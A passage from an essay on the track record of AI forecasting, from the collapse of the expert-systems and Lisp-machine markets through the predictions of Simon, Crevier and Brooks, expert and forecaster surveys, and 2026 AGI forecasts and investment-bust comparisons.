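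Few companies had a task like XCON's, which came up tens of thousands of times and had answers engineers could check. Savings of $100,000 a year from a system would barely cover the cost of one senior knowledge engineer. Haigh writes that companies had bought software to replace scarce experts, then had to hire new experts to maintain it.

Firms selling expert-system shells also had a problem with what they sold. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, explains that acquiring the knowledge was the major cost of an expert system, so an empty shell left the customer with most of the work. Customers wanted complete systems for their own line of business. Senator adds that a program could perform its task well and still save little, because the task was often a small part of the job. Doctors, for example, spend little of their time on diagnosis. None of the four best-known shell companies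 exists today, although some lasted into the 2000s. Rule-based processing survived as a feature of ordinary databases.

Lisp machines failed for a different reason. Lisp was the main programming language of AI research, and it ran slowly on the shared computers of the 1970s. Researchers at MIT designed a computer specially for it, and in 1980 they founded two rival firms, Symbolics and Lisp Machine Inc., to sell it. By 1987 general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun could run Lisp just as well for much less money. Sun could spread its development costs across many kinds of customer. The market for Lisp machines collapsed, ruining investors in AI hardware, but they could learn little from the collapse about the value of AI programs, which now ran on cheaper machines.

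DARPA turned away from the field at about the same time. At the end of 1987 it abandoned the autonomous land vehicle, the flagship of Strategic Computing. Jack Schwartz, who took over the agency's computing office that year, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding deeply. Haigh also mentions the general budget cuts of the Reagan years. These events can be explained without the complaints from company presidents that Schank had predicted. Strategic Computing's speech research went well, however, and a planning system that came out of the program was very useful to the military in the 1991 Gulf War.

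Drew McDermott's unlikely scenario largely came true within about five years, though Japan's project lasted until June 1992, ten months before Crevier's book came out.

### What people expected in the 1980s

Muehlhauser thinks the expert-systems boom was mostly about building profitable programs for narrow tasks, rather than repeating the mistaken prediction that machines would soon match people. Crevier remembered it the same way. When he read about expert systems in the early 1980s, he thought that "broad-based artificial intelligence might still be many years away", but that programs for single specialties were within reach.

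Muehlhauser also consulted a collection of published forecasts and found only three of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate for the human brain, an argument that had little to do with expert systems. The count is weak evidence because Muehlhauser found other forecasts in his reading that the collection had missed.

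The founders' remarks are better evidence. In 1967 Minsky had expected the problem of AI to be substantially solved within a generation, but in the mid-1980s he told Johnson it might take "a hundred years of hard work". McCarthy compared AI to genetics, which took about a century to get from Mendel's peas to the structure of DNA, and thought AI might take as long. Both men were talking to a journalist during a boom, when a bolder forecast would have been welcome.

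Some people did make grander claims. One company's brochure at the Austin conference read, "We've built a better brain". Fortune opened a 1982 article by asking whether AI researchers were "on the threshold of a breakthrough" towards genuine intelligence. Muehlhauser treats this as a hook, since the rest of the article is about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. The article ends with Patrick Winston of MIT worrying that a fad would create "romantic expectations" and then great disappointment.

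Muehlhauser's reading fits the leading American researchers and most corporate customers, but it fits Japan's Fifth Generation project, which frightened their governments into spending, much less well. The New York Review of Books, in a hostile review of a book about the project by Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, quoted the jacket's promise of machines that could "reason, draw conclusions, make judgments, and even understand the written and spoken word". Feigenbaum and McCorduck also imagined a robot that would bathe old people, feed them and listen to their stories. The project's own goals included holding conversations, translating languages and interpreting pictures, all within about ten years. Those goals are much closer to human-level AI than configuring a VAX is, and Japan's government paid for the project.

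## Forecasts since 1993, including Crevier's own

Ten months after Japan's Fifth Generation project ended, Crevier published a forecast of his own. According to Publishers Weekly, he expected computers to be able to reason "on a commonsensical level" by about 2020. The reviewer didn't quote Crevier's wording or give his reasons. That makes the forecast hard to score, because having common sense could mean passing a test of it or coping with an ordinary day.

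In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". When that period ended in 2023, nobody had created it.

### Did machines have common sense by 2020?

One well-known test of machine common sense uses Winograd schemas, sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The ladder wouldn't fit in the van because it was too long", "it" is the ladder, but replacing "long" with "short" makes "it" the van. Grammar doesn't determine the answer, so a reader has to know something about ladders and vans. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan et al., 2022) reports that by 2019 several language models trained on such problems got more than 90% of them right. If that counts as common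 sense, Crevier's forecast came true a year early.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell would not have counted it. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) noted that machines had already beaten human scores on tests with names like "reading comprehension" and "general language understanding". Some had done so by learning shortcuts, which are statistical patterns that produce correct answers without understanding. A program might choose the ladder, for instance, because "ladder" and "long" often appear together. In mid-2021 she still listed humanlike common sense among the field's open problems, so on this stricter reading Crevier's forecast did not come true by the date he gave.

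His forecast may not have been far off, at least for work done in words. By late 2026, language models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They could hardly do that if they regularly misunderstood what people leave unsaid.

Machines that have to move around are much further behind. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 that left robot taxis from Waymo, a Google company, blocking intersections where the traffic lights had gone dark. He quotes Waymo's explanation that the cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm, and that day the requests piled up. The cars still got through more than 7,000 dark signals, so staffing was partly to blame. Homes are harder for robots. According to Brooks's *House Cleaning My January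 1, 2018 Predictions*, by July 2026 nobody had shown even a laboratory robot that could navigate almost any American home, with its steps and clutter.

Crevier's date therefore looks good for language but too early for robots. It is hard to know how much credit he deserves, because language models learned their everyday knowledge from huge amounts of text, and his publisher had counted learning among the field's failures. The main attempt at the time to give computers such knowledge was Lenat's hand-written Cyc. Hans Moravec argued in *Ripples and Puddles* that even a successful Cyc would have broad verbal knowledge but lack sight and hearing.

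### Simon's predictions after 69 years

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Others had made much better forecasts by then. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1988 that a computer would beat a chess grandmaster in 1998, which The Independent treats as a near miss.

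Kurzweil's forecast was easier to make than Simon's, partly because he was closer to the event. By 1988 forecasters could also watch programs improve as computers got faster and estimate when one would beat the champion. Simon was relying on a discovery about how people think. Deep Blue won without it, and Moravec attributes the victory to enormous searches, stored openings and endgames, and careful tuning.

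The important new theorem he predicted took even longer. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A lenient judge could accept an earlier, smaller theorem, but not one proved by 1967.

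The other two predictions are harder to grade. Simon never said which critics had to admire the computer's music. Most theories in psychology are still not computer programs, though he could argue that his prediction also allowed for qualitative statements. In 1998 he still defended all four predictions as successful, which is fair only if we ignore their dates.

### The evidence for overconfidence

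In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala tested whether failures like Simon's were typical. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

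One folk theory holds that experts expect AI to arrive just before they die, in time to save them. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The predictions better fit the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) from journalists and other non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern.

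Armstrong and Sotala think this is to be expected, because experts do best at tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on. Someone who forecasts human-level AI in twenty years won't find out whether they were right until their career is nearly over. Armstrong and Sotala also argue that people can schedule "grind" fairly well but not insight. Their example of an insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when a proof would come, and an AI-assisted one arrived in November 2026. This supports the point that insights are hard to predict, but it also shows that they can come sooner than people expect.

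The clustering is weaker evidence than it sounds. Two-thirds of the experts gave some other date, and nobody can tell a good twenty-year forecast from a bad one until the twenty years are up. Muehlhauser also objects that the sample is narrow. He sorted 65 forecasts in a collection that grew out of the same search and found that 46 came from three groups. The earliest AI scientists made five, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s made 18, and people whom the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 made 23. People who share estimates with each other may settle on similar dates whether or not they are experts. Muehlhauser therefore declined to draw strong conclusions from the pattern.

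His own conclusion about the record is milder than the usual story. He found real overoptimism between 1956 and 1973, though later accounts often exaggerate it, and little talk of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect for years afterwards. He thinks he might well have believed the early forecasts himself if he had studied the问题 for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists. If he had spent more than 40 hours on it, with a funder waiting for a serious estimate, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Claude Shannon and John Pierce. He admits that he can't really know, since he knew how things had turned out. Shannon may not have been such a safe guide, since Mitchell quotes him in 1961 "confidently" expecting something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years.

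Mitchell thinks the trouble lies in how people imagine intelligence, and she describes four fallacies:

- **Success on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence.** The engineer Stuart Dreyfus, Hubert's brother, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon.
- **What is easy for people is easy for machines.** In practice, machines mastered chess long before they could walk down a crowded pavement.
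- **A program has the abilities its name suggests.** Drew McDermott complained in 1976 about researchers who named a piece of code "UNDERSTAND". He told them to call it "G0034" and see if they could still convince anyone that it understood something.
- **Intelligence is all in the brain.** If people think partly with their bodies, a program without one may be missing more than its makers suppose.

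She named driverless cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved much harder than people expected. Housekeeping robots are still missing and driverless cars still need human helpers, which fits her second and fourth fallacies. But OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational program, within a year and a half of her writing. Her examples of the first fallacy include a description of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, as a "step toward general intelligence". GPT-3's successors now write software and prove theorems, so that description looks fair.

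Brooks has the best personal record on the sceptical side. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In January 2026 he judged himself "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. By July he had graded everything dated before 2030, some of it early, which left 19 predictions open. One prediction was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong.

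Many of Brooks's predictions have the form "no earlier than", which can fail only if something happens too soon. If nobody ever builds a robot that can help old people wash and get out of bed, he will still have been right that it would not happen before 2028. He also judged himself generously on the most important AI question. He had predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as that thing, even though they are a form of deep learning, while admitting he had no idea it would be them. His record is good evidence about machines that have to work in streets and houses, but much weaker evidence about programs that work with text.

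In November 2026 Brooks published *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, which compares machine learning to steam power. Steam transformed one industry after another for about two hundred years, but turned out to be the wrong technology for aeroplanes. Brooks thinks current learning methods may reach a similar limit, but he doesn't predict when, writing "We do not know." He is probably right that they will have successors. But Pierce asked the optimists of 1961 how long he would have to wait, and the same question applies to Brooks's warning, which has no date.

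### The evidence that forecasts have become too slow

In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists when machines would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander graded their median answers and found that six milestones had come early, six were late, and the history essay had come in exactly the year they predicted.

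Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and this time the forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came late. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. ChatGPT met five of the milestones three months after the survey, though the experts had expected them to take between four and ten years. The experts also gave future dates for some milestones that had already been met, such as 2027 for a program beating top poker players, which had happened in 2019.

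The score of nine to none exaggerates the bias. Every median date in the second survey was 2024 or later, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander graded it in 2023. The eight big surprises are harder to dismiss. Alexander suspects that many experts pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the current year is. The typical forecast date moved back by three years in the six years between the surveys. The forecasts also depended on how a question was worded. In 2016 Grace got a median of 2061 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for the automation of every occupation.

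In the same survey, the experts of 2016 expected machines to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in about 2066, and those of 2022 expected this in 2037. Simon's prediction about theorems was for 1967. If the proofs of VP ≠ VNP count as the first such theorems, machines reached this point in 2026, 59 years later than Simon predicted and 40 years earlier than the experts of 2016 expected.

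Professional forecasters did no better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for a tournament, including specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) grades the forecasts on the first 38 questions to come due, including questions about AI scores on three benchmarks and the date an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

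| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four mistakes are related, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would have made all of them. The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the existing trend, although many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favored the formula.

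*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) complicates the idea that people now underestimate AI. Prieto found no overall bias in forecasts on 69 questions from an earlier contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, the number of research papers and, slightly, economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. Prieto notes that some of these measures have little to do with AI progress. One tracked supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

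### What insiders expect in late 2026

According to Mitchell, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecast in 2008 that AI would surpass human level in the mid-2020s. That was about 17 years ahead, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspicious. In November 2026, Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028, as Digg reported that month in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*.

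If "Minimal AGI" is roughly the target Legg had in mind in 2008, his predicted date has slipped by two or three years over eighteen years. I. J. Good's slipped by sixteen years between 1962 and 1970. So Legg has not kept predicting "twenty years", which counts in his favour. But "Minimal AGI" may be an easier target than his earlier one, which would hide some of the slippage.

The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* (October 2026) that his fellow co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a severe test, he has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing if it can derive general relativity.

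The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagrees with both. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he wrote that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 and doubted that many people would still say otherwise in public. By his own count, 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 had been correct. Legg and Marcus can't both be right about 2027 if they mean the same thing by AGI, but without an agreed test, each may still claim to have been right.

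Like Simon and Minsky, Legg and Hassabis are insiders with an interest in the field's success, but they have much more evidence. Simon had a theorem prover and a handful of small programs, while today's forecasters have years of measured progress across many tasks. Extending past trends has predicted benchmark scores well. Nobody has a comparable trend line for general intelligence, and the robots are a good reason to doubt that machines will match every human ability on the same schedule.

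### Arrival, cost and funding

People who compare the present with earlier AI booms and busts often treat three claims as one: that a capability will arrive by some date, that it will earn back its cost, and that investors or governments will keep paying for the research. Any of these can be true while another is false. In the 1970s, funding fell partly because of Congress and the Vietnam War, and in the 1980s, XCON probably saved its owner money while most sellers of expert-system shells were heading for failure.

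The share prices of 2026 are mainly evidence about funding. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. (December 2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Worse falls have happened many times. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, draw on Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies, about 200 of which had booms that required heavy construction. Three in four of those booms ended in a bust, and in the busts share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. One bust ruined British bicycle makers in the 1890s, even though bicycles worked.

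Warren and Gildea are more encouraging about cost. They estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service, whereas in past busts builders had built more than customers were paying for. To cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64% a year, to about 2.7 times its present level. If some of today's revenue comes from AI companies spending their investors' money on computing, it is weaker evidence that the final users are getting their money's worth.

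A bust could still delay new capabilities, because training and running large models is expensive. Legg presumably allowed for some chance of funding running short before 2028 when he gave his 65% estimate. If funding does run short, he could be wrong about the date even if the methods would have worked.
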